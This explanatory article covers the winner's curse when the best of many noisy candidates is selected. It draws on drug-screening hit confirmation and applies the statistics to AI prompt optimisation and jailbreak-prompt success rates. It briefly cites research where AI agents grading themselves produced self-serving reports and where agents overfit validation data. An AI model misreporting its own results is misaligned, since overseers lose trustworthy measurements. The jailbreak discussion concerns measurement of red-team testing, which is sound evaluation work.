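# Winner's curse in best-of-many selection: retesting top-scoring AI outputs and jailbreak prompts on fresh data

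## Why the best of many noisy scores is too high

The winner's curse is a statistical bias that appears when people measure many things imperfectly, pick the one with the highest measurement and treat that measurement as accurate, when on average it is too high. Developers of AI systems encounter this bias constantly, because much of their work is trying many versions of something and keeping the best. They might test fifty wordings of an instruction, or a few hundred "jailbreak" prompts meant to make a chatbot break its own rules. Chemists encounter it when they test a large library of compounds for biological activity and pursue the ones that look most active.

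A *candidate* is anything being compared. Its *screen score* is its score on the data used to choose the winner, and its *true rate* is the average score it would get over unlimited new trials of the same kind. *Inflation* is the screen score minus the true rate. Nobody can observe a true rate directly, but an evaluator can measure the winner again on *fresh data*, meaning trials or tasks that played no part in creating or choosing it. The second score is usually lower. This drop is an example of regression to the mean, the tendency for extreme results to be followed by less extreme ones when the same things are measured again.

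The term "winner's curse" comes from the oil industry. AAPG Explorer, a petroleum geologists' magazine, traces it to a 1971 article on bidding for drilling rights by Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at Atlantic Richfield. Thaler (1988) explains their reasoning in *The Winner's Curse*. Even if the bidders' estimates of a tract are right on average, the company that wins the auction tends to be one whose experts guessed too high. Thaler also recounts an experiment in which Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars worth $8 to business students. The students' average estimate was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that the bias doesn't require rival bidders. A lone decision maker who ranks options by unbiased estimates and takes the top one should still expect its value to fall short of the estimate. The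 same bias appears in genome-wide association studies, which often test a million or more DNA variants for links with a trait. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes how a variant's estimated effect tends to be smaller in a replication than in the study that discovered it.

### From fair scores to a biased winner

Write each screen score as a sum:

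screen score = true rate + noise

Noise is the difference between a measured score and the candidate's true rate, its long-run average. It comes from the choice of test questions, the randomness in the model's sampling, and borderline rulings by the judge (the person, program or model that decides whether an output counts as a success). Suppose the noise averages zero for every candidate, so that each score is unbiased on its own. Each score is still the sum of a true rate and noise, and either can make it high. The candidate with the highest score usually has both a high true rate and noise that raised its score.

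The top score can be too high even when no one has made a mistake. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains this for researchers who use language models to label texts. Prompts with the same true performance still score differently on a finite labelled set, so the top score is biased upward even when nobody has trained a model on those labels.

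A short proof in Ben-Haim (2019), *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, compares the candidate with the highest score, W, with the candidate that is truly best, B, which may be the same one. W's inflation is its score minus its true rate. Since W's true rate is no higher than B's, this inflation is at least W's score minus B's true rate. Since W's score is no lower than B's, the inflation is also at least B's score minus B's true rate. Which candidate is B doesn't depend on the scores, so the noise in B's score averages zero, and W's inflation therefore averages zero or more. The proof doesn't require independent errors or a bell-shaped distribution, but it gives only the direction of the bias. The size depends on how the scores are distributed.

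### How much of a lead is real

The standard model takes both parts of the sum to be normally distributed. True rates vary around a group mean μ with standard deviation s. The noise has standard deviation e, the same for every candidate, and is unrelated to the true rates. Scores then have variance s² + e²; call its square root σ. The share of that variance due to real differences is

h² = s² / (s² + e²)

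With perfect measurement h² is 1. If all the candidates are equally good, h² is 0 and the ranking is pure noise. Given a candidate's score, its expected true rate is

expected true rate = μ + h² × (score − μ)

So a share h² of the candidate's lead over the group mean is real, and the rest is noise that will not recur on a retest. Statisticians call this pull towards the average *shrinkage*. The symbol h² comes from genetics, where it stands for heritability. A breeder who selects animals with a lead over the herd average can expect their offspring to keep a share h² of that lead.

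What remains is the size of the winner's lead. Among K candidates with independent scores, the top one leads the mean by σ × κ on average, where κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten, 2.25 for fifty and 2.75 for two hundred. Since a share 1 − h² of the lead is noise,

inflation = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested the normal model on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a language model wrote four rewrites, and the researchers scored each on 600 extra items. They used a small part of those items to choose the best rewrite and the rest to check it. With 16 items for choosing, the winner kept between 1% and 51% of its measured lead, depending on the setting. Over nine settings and selection sets of 8 to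 256 items, the share predicted by the normal model differed from the observed share by 0.064 on average. The normal model overestimated the share where a few rewrites were catastrophically bad, presumably because such outliers raise s without making the top candidates easier to tell apart.

A larger test comes from genetics, with a related correction for results that pass a significance threshold. Palmer and Pe'er (2017), in *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability*, gathered 1,652 genetic associations from 100 papers. The uncorrected effect sizes implied that 90.7% would replicate, the corrected ones implied 53.8%, and 48% did. The remaining gap arose because some papers overstated the size of their replication samples and some tried to replicate in a population of different ancestry. In the 39 papers with neither problem, the correction predicted 458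 replications out of 707, and 457 occurred.

### Fifty prompts of equal quality

Suppose a developer writes fifty variants of a prompt, all with a true accuracy of 70%, and scores each on a separate set of 100 test items. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 percentage points. Because the variants have the same true accuracy, h² is 0 and the inflation is 4.6 × 2.25 = 10.3 points. The top-scoring variant would therefore score about 80% on its original items but about 70% on fresh ones, like the other forty-nine.

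An ordinary confidence interval does not show that the top score is too high. Around a score of 80% on 100 items, the usual 95% interval runs from about 72% to 88% and excludes the true value. The interval is meant for a prompt that the developer chose before seeing any scores, but the developer reported this prompt because it scored high.

The bias can be larger when the noise is not normal. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) gives the exact limits. For fifty candidates with independent and identically distributed errors, the largest error averages 2.25 standard errors if the noise is normal, but it can average as much as 4.9 under other distributions. Accuracy over 100 items is close enough to normal to use 2.25 here.

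In practice the developer would probably run all fifty variants on the *same* 100 items, which helps. An easy batch of items lifts every score together, and an error that all candidates share cannot decide which of them wins. If the errors of any two candidates have correlation ρ, then a share ρ of the noise variance is common to all and a share 1 − ρ is private to each. Only the private part affects the choice, and its standard deviation is √(1 − ρ) times that of the whole. The inflation shrinks by the same factor:

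inflation = √(1 − ρ) × 4.6 × 2.25

The inflation is then 7.3 points at ρ = 0.5 and 3.3 points at ρ = 0.9. At ρ = 0.5, the fifty variants inflate the top score about as much as eleven independent ones would, so their *effective number of candidates* is eleven. The factor √(1 − ρ) is exact when the true rates are equal. When they differ, correlation reduces the inflation somewhat more than this factor implies, because with less noise specific to each variant, more of the winner's lead is real.

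The shared error remains in the reported number. It averages zero over many possible test sets, but on any one test set all fifty scores may be a few points too high or too low, and only testing on fresh items can show this.

Viakhirev and colleagues compared the two designs using eight configurations of one small language model, varying the sampling temperature, the number of worked examples in the prompt and whether the model reasoned step by step. Each design used 64 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions. When all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions, the winner's score exceeded its true rate by 3.5 points on average (the sum of the study's figures for "optimism" and "regret"). When each configuration answered eight separate questions, the excess was 21.4 points. Much of that gap arises because each configuration answered eight times as many questions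 in the shared design, which also required eight times as many model runs. The gap therefore overstates the effect of correlation alone. Still, sharing questions is clearly better for someone who is short of test questions but not computing time.

### Two hundred attack prompts, ten tries each

Jailbreak tests often have more candidates, fewer trials for each, and real differences among them. Suppose a tester has 200 attack prompts whose true success rates follow a Beta(1,9) distribution. This distribution has a mean of 10%, and its density is highest at 0 and falls steadily toward 1, so most of the prompts rarely work and a few work fairly often. Only about one prompt in 3,800 has a true rate of 60% or more.

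The tester tries each of the 200 prompts ten times. The top-scoring prompt succeeds six times in about 41% of such screens and seven times in about 27%, so its apparent success rate will typically be 60% or 70%.

A prompt that succeeds in six of ten tries has an expected true success rate of 35% if the true rates of all prompts follow a Beta(1, 9) distribution. With that distribution, Bayes' rule adds 1 to the successes and 9 to the failures, so six successes and four failures become 7 and 13, and the expected rate is 7/20. The prompt is still much better than average, but ten new tries would yield 3.5 successes on average, so reporting "60%" overstates the attack's expected success rate by 25 percentage points.

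The formula with h² gives the same answer. The variance of the true rates is 0.0082, and the average noise variance with ten tries is also 0.0082, so h² is one half. The expected true rate is then 10% plus half of the 50-point lead, or 35%. With 100 tries per prompt, h² would rise to 0.91, and a prompt with 60 successes would have an expected true rate of 55%.

This calculation does not depend on the number of competitors. If the tester knows how true rates are distributed, six successes out of ten give the same estimate whether the prompt beat 199 others or was the only one tested. A larger field does raise the average inflation of winners, because it makes a score of six or seven more likely to turn up. In practice, the tester does not know the distribution and must estimate the spread of true rates from the scores themselves.

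The normal formula for the winner's inflation is less accurate here. It gives about 18 points, but the average over many such screens is about 26. A Beta(1,9) distribution has a long right tail, so the highest scores it produces tend to be further above the mean than those from a normal distribution with the same spread.

### What makes the inflation grow

With h² written out, the inflation formula becomes e² / √(s² + e²) × κ. The inflation grows with more candidates, which raise κ, with fewer trials, which raise e, and with smaller real differences, which lower s. The table shows what the normal formula gives for the fifty-prompt example when one factor changes at a time.

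| Version of the fifty-prompt example | Inflation (points) |
|---|---|
| As above: 50 candidates, 100 items each, equal true rates | 10.3 |
| 10 candidates | 7.1 |
| 200 candidates | 12.6 |
| 400 items each | 5.2 |
| True rates with a standard deviation of 4.6 points | 7.3 |
| True rates with a standard deviation of 9.2 points | 4.6 |

The inflation in the top score grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 10 to 200 candidates less than doubles it. Inflation falls with the square root of the number of test items, so halving it among equally good candidates takes four times as many items.

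Differences in the candidates' true values reduce the inflation of the winning score, but by less than Smith and Winkler first reported. They simulated three options with true values a fixed distance apart and noise of one standard deviation, and measured the expected disappointment, which is the average amount by which the winner's score exceeds its true value. For options one standard deviation apart, they reported 0.22 standard deviations, compared with 0.85 for equal options. After a reader's query led them to an error in the simulation, Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the 0.22 to 0.54. For options two standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment is still 0.21, even though the best option wins 92% of the time.

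The inflation can be much smaller when candidates are tested on the same items and differ in real ability. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) examined a leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, on which the best of 173 models scored 79.2%. If the models were all equally good and their errors independent, the top scores would be inflated by about 5 points under the normal formula. After accounting for the shared tasks and the actual spread of scores, Xu and colleagues estimate 0.9 points. They also point out that keeping test questions secret does not prevent this bias, because it comes from sampling noise and arises even if no model has seen the questions.

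Scores also tend to be too high when someone keeps every candidate above a cutoff, as drug screeners do, rather than only the best one. The candidates that barely passed are the most suspect. *An empirical investigation into the impact of winner's curse* shows this with genetic variants associated with body mass index. The investigators split the data from a large British health study 100 times. In the splits where a variant passed the significance threshold, its apparent effect was up to five times its average over all the splits. For the variants with the strongest evidence, the apparent effect was less than 25% above that average.

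A cutoff can inflate a score even when there is only one candidate. Hu and Tang consider a proposed change that actually lowers performance by one standard error of the measurement. The measured effect is unbiased, but if developers keep the change only when it seems to help, then in the cases where they keep it, they will overstate its effect by 1.53 standard errors on average.

### Luck in selection and overfitting by search

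So far we have assumed that the candidates do not depend on the scores, but in many searches they do. An optimizer, for example, checks which test items the current prompt fails, writes a new prompt to fix those failures, and scores it on the same items. The new prompt may then contain information about the test. This problem is called adaptive overfitting, and it is separate from lucky selection among candidates written in advance. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a search reuses benchmark items, they help produce the winner as well as measure it.

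In theory, the error can be much larger when an analyst chooses questions based on earlier answers than when all the questions are fixed in advance. Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, review the known bounds on the error when an analyst puts t questions to a data set of n examples. If the questions are fixed in advance, the error grows as √(log t / n). If each question may depend on earlier answers, the simplest guarantee is √(t / n), and the best known method, which adds noise to the answers, achieves t^(1/4) / √n. Going from 50 questions to 5,000 multiplies the first bound by about 1.5, the second by 10 and the third by 3.2 (ignoring minor factors). These are all upper bounds, and the last two allow for an analyst who exploits every answer as fully as possible.

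Actual searches seem to stay well below them. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026), AI agents developed machine learning models on eight datasets while seeing only scores on a validation set, the data used for comparing attempts. A second agent then tried to reproduce each result from the training data and a summary of 32 tokens, roughly two dozen words, and largely succeeded. That would be hard to explain if the results had depended on quirks of the validation set, because so short a summary can hold little information about them. The researchers also provoked overfitting by giving agents the validation data itself and telling them to maximize the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, that score was more than 10% better than the score on untouched data. Those gains disappeared when another agent worked from a short summary.

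Apparent overfitting can turn out to be noise. Earlier studies of AI research agents found that results on real test data peaked and then declined as the search went on, and attributed the decline to overfitting. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) reproduced the decline with agents that graded themselves on data splits they had made. When the researchers fixed the splits, hid the labels and moved the grading outside the agents' control, the decline disappeared, and after 72 hours the agents' average percentile rank in data science competitions was 18.4 points higher. Choosing the final entry on the data that had guided the search worked almost as well as choosing it on unseen data, which would be surprising if the search had overfit. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the original decline to lucky splits, but their new procedure also prevented buggy grading code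 and self-serving reports from affecting the scores, so luck may explain only part of the improvement.

Hu and Tang found that measured gains were less inflated after the first round in loops that keep a rewrite whenever it beats the current instruction on a reused set of items. For changes accepted in the first round, with 16 items, the measured gain exceeded the real one by 9.1 points on average, close to the 9.0 predicted by their model of pure selection luck. For later changes, which had to beat an instruction already selected on those items, the excess was 5.2 points, compared with the model's 9.7. One possible reason is that luck has already raised the current instruction's score, so a rewrite's own luck must offset that before it adds to the measured gain.

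A retest on fresh data exposes both lucky noise and a fit to particular test items, because neither carries over to new items. A calculation with h² accounts only for lucky noise. It assumes that each candidate's noise averages zero before selection, which isn't true of a prompt written to fix failures on the same test items.

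## How drug screening picks hits and confirms them

Drug screeners deal with the winner's curse mainly by measuring again. In high-throughput screening, robots test a library of thousands or hundreds of thousands of compounds for one biological effect. Each compound is a candidate, and its first measurement is its screen score. A *hit* is a compound whose screen score passes a threshold. Screeners then pull the hits from the library and retest them, a step they call *cherry-picking*, which isn't a pejorative term here. The *confirmation rate* is the share of hits that pass the threshold again.

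*Inhibitors of the integrase–transportin-SR2 interaction block HIV nuclear import* (Demeulemeester, Blokken and colleagues, 2018) describes a search for HIV drugs that shows the whole procedure. HIV must get its genetic material into the nucleus of a human cell, and one of its proteins, integrase, seems to help by binding to a human transport protein. The researchers wanted compounds that would keep the two proteins apart.

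### From library to hit list

They selected 25,608 compounds for chemical variety and drug-like properties, leaving out structures with known toxicity. In their assay, or laboratory test, each protein attached to its own kind of bead. When the proteins bound, they brought the beads close together and the beads glowed. A compound that blocked the binding dimmed the light.

Robots put the library compounds into 384-well plastic plates, one compound per well, all at the same concentration. On every plate, 64 wells held controls instead. Half of the controls contained a substance that blocks the binding completely, and half contained no blocker. These two groups defined 100% and 0% inhibition, so the researchers could place every compound on that scale.

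Controls also show whether a plate is fit to use. The standard measure is the Z′ factor, which Hanley (2019), in *The Distribution of Standard Deviations Applied to High Throughput Screening*, credits to Zhang, Chung and Oldenburg:

Z′ = 1 − 3 × (SD of high controls + SD of low controls) / (difference between their means)

Z′ would be 1 if the controls had no noise. It is 0 when the bands of three standard deviations around the means of the two control groups just touch. The median Z′ in the HIV screen was 0.76, and no plate failed. But a good Z′ doesn't guarantee good readings for the compounds. Rockefeller University's *Preparing for High-Throughput Screening* recommends a small pilot screen partly because real compounds can cause problems that never appear in the controls.

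Most large screens measure each compound once. *Rescue of mutant gonadotropin-releasing hormone receptor function independent of cognate receptor activity* describes a screen that tested 646,275 compounds in one well each and produced 4,820 hits. Retesting each hit once takes 4,820 wells, compared with 646,275 for the whole library.

Before choosing hits, screeners normalise the readings so that a compound isn't picked just because it sat on a bright plate or in a warm corner. Percent inhibition normalises against the controls. A Z score uses the library compounds instead, giving the number of standard deviations between a compound's reading and the mean of its plate. It works if most compounds on the plate are inactive.

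Neither method corrects for differences within a plate. Wells near the edge may lose more water to evaporation, or one row may receive slightly too much liquid. The B score corrects for such patterns by subtracting the median of each row and each column, repeating this until little changes, and dividing what remains by the typical spread on the plate. A few extreme wells hardly move a median, so real hits do little to distort the correction. Wu, Liu and Sui (2008), in *Quantitative assessment of hit detection and confirmation*, found that adjusting for position generally helped but could overcorrect, which a robust test for position effects can prevent.

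Normalisation removes errors that many wells share, but not the random error in each well, which can make an inactive compound register as a hit.

The threshold can be a fixed level of effect, a number of standard deviations or a quota such as the top 1%. A quota always yields hits, even from a library in which nothing works. The HIV researchers used a fixed level, 50% inhibition, and got 409 hits, or 1.6% of the library. Three standard deviations is also a common choice. *Identification of Small Molecule Inhibitors of Clostridium perfringens ε-Toxin Cytotoxicity* (Lewis, Weaver and McClain, 2010) used it with B scores to look for compounds that protect cells from a bacterial toxin. Some screeners combine two rules. *A high-throughput target-based screening approach*, a search for tuberculosis drugs among 137,585 compounds, required at least 25% inhibition and a reading above three times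 the plate's standard deviation.

If noise is normally distributed, about 0.13% of inactive compounds will score more than three standard deviations above the mean. Lewis and colleagues screened 151,616 compounds, so they could expect about 200 false hits from noise alone. Because inactive compounds make up nearly the whole library, the chance that a hit is inactive can be far higher than the 0.13% chance that an inactive compound becomes a hit.

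### What the follow-up tests remove

Demeulemeester and colleagues retested each of their 409 hits twice in the same assay. This time 126 fell short of 50% inhibition and 283 were confirmed, a rate of 69%. Retesting under the original conditions removes hits that came from chance variation in the reading or a one-off accident such as dust in the well. It also removes some compounds with a real effect close to the threshold. It cannot remove a compound that interferes with the assay in the same way every time.

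To find those, the group ran a *counter-screen*, a test that compounds can score positive on only for the wrong reason. They replaced the two proteins with a single one that binds both kinds of bead. The mixture then glows whether or not a compound affects integrase, so a compound that still dims the light must be interfering with the beads or the light itself. Of the 283 confirmed hits, 98 passed. The counter-screen eliminated the other 185, more than the retest did.

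The researchers then measured a *dose-response curve* for each of the 98 compounds. They tested each compound at a series of concentrations, each a third of the one before, and estimated the concentration that halves the binding. Only 14 compounds halved it at concentrations below 10 micromolar. A curve provides several new measurements of each compound, and a real effect should change with the dose in an orderly way, which chance readings rarely do. But many forms of interference also grow with the dose, so a smooth curve doesn't prove that a compound works as intended.

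A second counter-screen used an unrelated pair of proteins to catch compounds that break up protein pairs in general. It left 23 first-choice compounds and 25 in reserve.

All the tests so far had used the library's own samples. The group then bought new samples of the leading hits, and five failed with the new material, leaving seven. Those five had already passed a duplicate retest, two counter-screens and a dose-response test. The paper doesn't give the cause, but stored samples can degrade, contain an impurity or carry the wrong label, and a retest from the same stock repeats any such error. Rockefeller University's *From Screening Hit to Evidence* therefore advises confirming hits under the original conditions but with an independent sample where possible.

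The same guide recommends confirming important findings with an *orthogonal assay*, which tests for the same biological effect using a different detection method. According to the guide, agreement between independent methods is often more informative than many repeats of one measurement. Repetition averages out only the errors that vary between runs.

### Replicates in the first screen

Hits tend to score lower on retest even when the test is unchanged, an effect called regression to the mean. Rico-Bautista, Yang and colleagues (2010) use it to explain their results in *Chemical genetics approach to restoring p27Kip1 reveals novel compounds with antiproliferative activity*. They were screening for compounds that raise levels of p27, a protein that restrains cell division and is scarce in many cancers. They write that compounds scoring high in the first screen will appear less potent in the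 second, and that the weaker hits often fail. This is true on average, though an individual hit can do better the second time.

The first screen measured each of 7,368 compounds twice. The researchers retested the 109 strongest, all with Z scores of at least 3, in the same assay, and 60 were still positive. Measuring each compound twice had reduced the noise, but selection still inflated the hits' scores.

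Replicates in the first screen let a screener average readings and also check assumptions about the noise. With one reading per compound, the screener can't tell noise from real differences and has to assume that the noise is bell-shaped and equally large for every compound. Two readings of each compound make it possible to check this assumption, because the gap between them is due to noise alone.

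Hanley ran this check on three public screens, which together had duplicate readings of 871,060 compounds. In a screen for compounds that inhibit the bacterium *E. coli*, the gaps between duplicate readings fitted a single normal noise process for all but 0.06% of compounds. In a screen related to prion disease, 4,620 compounds had a standard deviation more than twice the typical value, where normal noise would have produced about 1,730. These erratic compounds are more likely than the others to cross a common threshold by chance.

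Replicates also make it less likely that a screen misses an active compound that scores low by chance. A cherry-picked retest can remove a false hit, but it can't recover an active compound that scored low the first time, because nobody measures it again. It also doesn't show how many such compounds there were. Hanley estimates that about 66,000 compounds in the three screens didn't belong to the main inactive group, far more than the few thousand that screens of this size usually report as active. Many of the 66,000 were hidden among the inactive compounds. The estimate depends on how well a normal curve describes the inactive group, and a compound that differs statistically from the rest may still be useless as a drug.

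Running replicates in the first pass is expensive. In the HIV screen, the duplicate retest took 818 wells, about 3% of the additional 25,608 needed to duplicate the first pass. For a screener who can accept missing some active compounds, a single pass followed by a careful retest is an efficient design.

*Design and Analysis Strategies for Pooling in High Throughput Screening* examines designs that mix several compounds in each well and put each compound in several different mixtures. In one example, each compound is in four wells, and a screener can keep only compounds for which at least three of those wells show an effect. This rule reduces false hits but also loses some real ones.

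### How many hits survive

Published confirmation rates vary widely, and so do the tests used to produce them. The clearest evidence on noise comes from Zhang, Wu and Sills (2005), in *Probing the Primary Screening Efficiency by Multiple Replicate Testing*. They screened about 25,000 random compounds several times in one biological test, using two detection methods, and counted how often a hit in one run was also a hit in another.

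| Screen | First measurement | Retest | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Wu and Sills | About 25,000 compounds, repeated runs | Another run of the same assay | 65% or more |
| Demeulemeester and colleagues | 25,608 compounds, once each | Twice, same assay | 283 of 409 (69%) |
| Rico-Bautista and colleagues | 7,368 compounds, twice each | Same assay | 60 of 109 (55%) |
| Lewis and colleagues | 151,616 compounds, once each | Three times, with twice the toxin | 158 of 915 (17%) |

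Some of the 83% of toxin hits that failed the retest in the last row may have been real. Lewis and colleagues doubled the toxin dose for the retest, so a compound that really protected cells from the first dose could fail against the second. They think the higher dose explains at least part of the low rate. They also changed the comparison. In the first screen a hit had to stand out from the other compounds, and in the retest it had to beat control wells containing toxin but no compound. The 17% therefore reflects both lucky first readings and a harder test, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

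Changing the conditions for the retest can also raise the confirmation rate. In *High-throughput screening identifies inhibitors of DUX4-induced myoblast toxicity*, researchers screened 43,000 compounds for protection of muscle cells and retested 1,280 hits at three doses, one below the original dose, one equal to it and one three times as high. Slightly under half were active at one or more doses. The rate at the original dose alone may well have been lower, because each compound had three chances to pass, including one at the higher dose.

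Assay interference also inflates confirmation rates, because it repeats as reliably as a real effect. Of the 20 most active compounds in the retest by Lewis and colleagues, 11 belonged to two chemical families that raised the signal even without toxin. A large survey of public data, *Towards a systematic assessment of assay interference*, found that 93.1% of compounds with unusually high hit rates across many assays had also been active in confirmatory tests.

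*Physiologically relevant orthogonal assays for the discovery of small-molecule modulators* offers rare data on whether the same compounds fail in different tests. The researchers took 58 compounds that had been active in two assays with different detection methods and retested them in both. One assay confirmed 64% and the other 69%. If failures in the two assays had been unrelated, about 44% of the compounds would have passed both, but 59% did. The same compounds therefore tended to fail both assays, which suggests that many of them had weak true effects or faulty samples and that bad luck in a single reading was not the main cause.

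*Machine Learning Assisted Hit Prioritization for High Throughput Screening in Drug Discovery* (Boldini, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) gives the widest range. Across 17 public datasets, between 11% and 91% of first-screen hits were inactive or inconclusive in later tests, with a median of 48%. Boldini and colleagues had excluded campaigns where this share was below 5% or above 95%, so the full range is wider. They also kept each campaign's own definition of activity. Some of the later tests repeated the measurement, which can reveal only random fluctuations and one-off faults. Others measured a dose-response curve, which can also expose certain kinds of interference. A "false positive" may therefore be a lucky reading in one dataset and a compound that glows by itself in another.

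Drug screening gives no single benchmark for retesting AI outputs or prompts. The closest parallel to rerunning a winning prompt under identical conditions is repeating the same assay unchanged, where roughly 55% to 70% of hits passed again. That rate depends on the threshold and on how many candidates had a real effect.

### Predicting the confirmation rate

Both dependencies can be written down. Let *a* be the share of the library that is truly active, *p* the chance that an active compound passes the threshold, and *f* the chance that an inactive one does. Then

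share of hits that are active = a × p / (a × p + (1 − a) × f)

Active compounds are rare, so *a* is tiny and the result depends heavily on *f*. Reducing assay error at a given threshold lowers *f*. Raising the threshold at a given error also lowers *f*, but it lowers *p* too.

In *A Miniaturized Glucocorticoid Receptor Translocation Assay Using Enzymatic Fragment Complementation*, Zhu, Zheng and colleagues give numbers for every term. They tested 9,920 compounds at 7 to 15 concentrations each to find ones that move a hormone receptor into the cell nucleus. They used the full concentration-response curves to identify the active compounds, then treated the readings at a single concentration as an ordinary screen.

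Of 57 compounds with convincing curves, 50 passed a threshold of three standard deviations. Only 1.3% of the other 9,864 compounds passed, but that added 129 inactive hits, so just 50 of the 179 hits, or 28%, were truly active. If the noise had been normally distributed, *f* would have been 0.13%, about 13 inactive compounds would have passed, and the formula would have predicted that 79% of hits were truly active.

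Raising the threshold to six standard deviations increased the share of hits that were active to 55% (38 of 69), but the higher threshold missed a third of the active compounds, compared with 12% before. Normally distributed noise would exceed six standard deviations in about one in a billion readings, so the other 31 hits are strong evidence that the noise has a heavier tail. A few of them may have had weak effects, because some compounds showed activity only at the highest concentration tested. Counting those compounds as active raises the share at three standard deviations from 28% to 42%, still far below 79%.

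Wu and colleagues reached the same conclusion from an experiment that tested every compound 42 times over 14 concentrations. Error rates calculated from a normal distribution did not match the actual ones, because the tails of the noise had a different shape. Estimating the noise distribution from the screen itself worked better. Most compounds have no effect, so the bulk of the scores reflects noise alone. The share of false hits predicted from this *empirical null* was very close to the observed share.

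Real effects vary continuously in size and can fall just above or just below a retest threshold, but the formula treats compounds as either active or inactive. In the normal model from the previous section, an excellent assay might have h² = 0.9, meaning that 90% of the variance in scores is real. If screeners keep every compound that scores more than three standard deviations above the mean and retest it once against the same threshold, only about 45% will pass. Most hits score only slightly above the threshold. Their average score is 3.28 standard deviations above the mean, so their expected average on retest is 90% of that, or 2.95, which is just below the threshold. More replicates in the retest would not help, because most of these hits have true effects below the threshold. A retest without any noise would confirm about 43%.

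Real libraries often do better than this, because their few strong compounds score far above the cutoff. Still, the confirmation rate can be low even when the assay is good and the effects are real. A hit that falls from 3.2 to 2.9 on retest counts as a failure, just like one that falls to zero, so the retest scores are worth reporting along with the pass rate.

### Why screeners measure again instead of correcting the score

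Boldini and colleagues report that universities and industry usually rank hits by their raw first reading and then run more experiments. None of the campaigns described here relied on a first score shrunk towards the average by calculation. For people reusing screening data, *Benchmarking Data Sets from PubChem BioAssay Data* recommends using results from a first screen only where a confirmatory assay has checked the active compounds.

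Screeners retest hits instead of calculating a correction partly because, when about 1% of the library qualifies, measuring every hit several more times costs far less than the screen did. A calculation also needs a model of the noise and of the true effects, and the heavy tails that Zhu and Wu found show how badly a convenient model can fail among the highest scores. Finally, screeners have limited use for a corrected version of the first measurement. They want to know which compounds to pursue, and the dose-response curve soon replaces percent inhibition at one concentration with an estimate of potency.

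Retest results can also become biased if someone selects on them. Lewis and colleagues ranked their 158 confirmed hits by retest results and studied the top 20. Those 20 scores were again the best of many, though the inflation was probably smaller because each score was an average of several readings.

When screeners do use calculation, they mostly use it to decide what to measure. Wu and colleagues proposed a summary score that helps estimate in advance how many hits will be confirmed. Boldini and colleagues trained a machine learning model on the first screen to separate hits from inactive compounds by their chemical structure, then moved hits that looked out of place down the list. On 15 of 17 public datasets, this method found truly active compounds more efficiently than ranking by the first reading. One likely reason is that compounds that interfere with an assay can produce some of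 its strongest signals, which puts them at the top of the usual ranking.

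## Deciding what was selected and what rate is being claimed

The parts of a drug screen have counterparts in an AI evaluation, but some match better than others. A screener who retests a hit knows to measure the same compound at the same concentration in the same assay. In an AI evaluation, the winner could be a single answer, the prompt that produced it or the whole system that ran the prompt. These have different true rates, so each needs its own retest.

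| Drug screen | AI evaluation | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Compound | Candidate: a response, prompt, configuration or model | A hosted model can change while keeping its name |
| Well | Trial: one run of a candidate on one task or request, with a verdict | The task, the response and the verdict can each add noise |
| Plate effect | Judge version or test date, which can shift many scores together | Later candidates in a search may really be better |
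| Hit threshold | Success criterion, such as how harmful an answer must be to count | Screeners apply the threshold once per compound, judges apply the criterion to every trial |
| Replicate | New sample: another response to the same prompt | Scoring a saved response again is not a full replicate |

In most screens, a compound passes or fails a threshold on one reading. In a jailbreak test, the judge applies the success criterion to every response, and the evaluator averages the verdicts into a success rate for each prompt. The evaluator then makes a second cut by keeping the prompts with the highest rates, and the winner's curse arises at this step.

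In the screen described in *Accelerated hit identification with target evaluation, deep learning and automated labs*, researchers checked the control wells on all 153 plates and reran the three plates that failed. An evaluator can do something similar by saving a set of responses with known verdicts and rescoring them whenever the judge changes. *Systematic error detection in experimental high-throughput screening* covers another way to look for faults, which is to count the hits from each well position. An evaluator could count winners by judge version and test date, but the counts would be harder to interpret. A compound's position on a plate usually has nothing to do with its activity, whereas later prompts are written to improve on earlier ones. If most winners come from the last day, the prompts may have improved or the judge may have become more lenient. Rescoring some of the old responses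 would help to tell which.

Sending a saved response back to the judge can reveal only noise in the judge's scoring, just as reading the same well twice in a compound screen can reveal only noise in the reading. Drawing a new response to the same prompt is a replicate, like filling a second well with the same compound. Trying the prompt on new requests goes further than a replicate and is closer to testing the compound on different cells.

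### The true rate of a response, a prompt and a system

A selected response is a fixed text, so only its scoring can vary. Its true rate is the share of times the judge would pass that text. If the judge is a program that always gives the same verdict, the true rate is 0 or 1 and a single run is enough to determine it. If the judge is a person or a language model, a borderline response might pass on six readings out of ten. The top response from a large batch will therefore tend to score lower when such a judge reads it again.

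If a selected prompt targets one particular request, the evaluator can estimate its success rate over new responses by sending it repeatedly and counting the successes. Many jailbreak prompts, however, are templates that an attacker can wrap around any request. A template's true success rate is an average over new requests as well as new responses, so repeating the original requests cannot measure it.

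A selected configuration or model has an accuracy rate on new tasks. NIST, the US standards agency, encourages evaluators to specify which kind of accuracy they are estimating. According to Executive Gov's summary of the agency's 2026 publication, *benchmark accuracy* is performance on a fixed set of questions, and *generalized accuracy* is performance across a broader population of similar questions.

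Whether a score is inflated can depend on which rate is claimed. In the earlier example, fifty prompts with a true accuracy of 70% were each scored on their own 100 questions, and the top score was about 10 points too high. If the model always gives the same answer to the same question, rerunning the winning prompt on its own questions would return the same 80%. That figure is the prompt's exact benchmark accuracy, but it still overstates the generalized accuracy by about 10 points.

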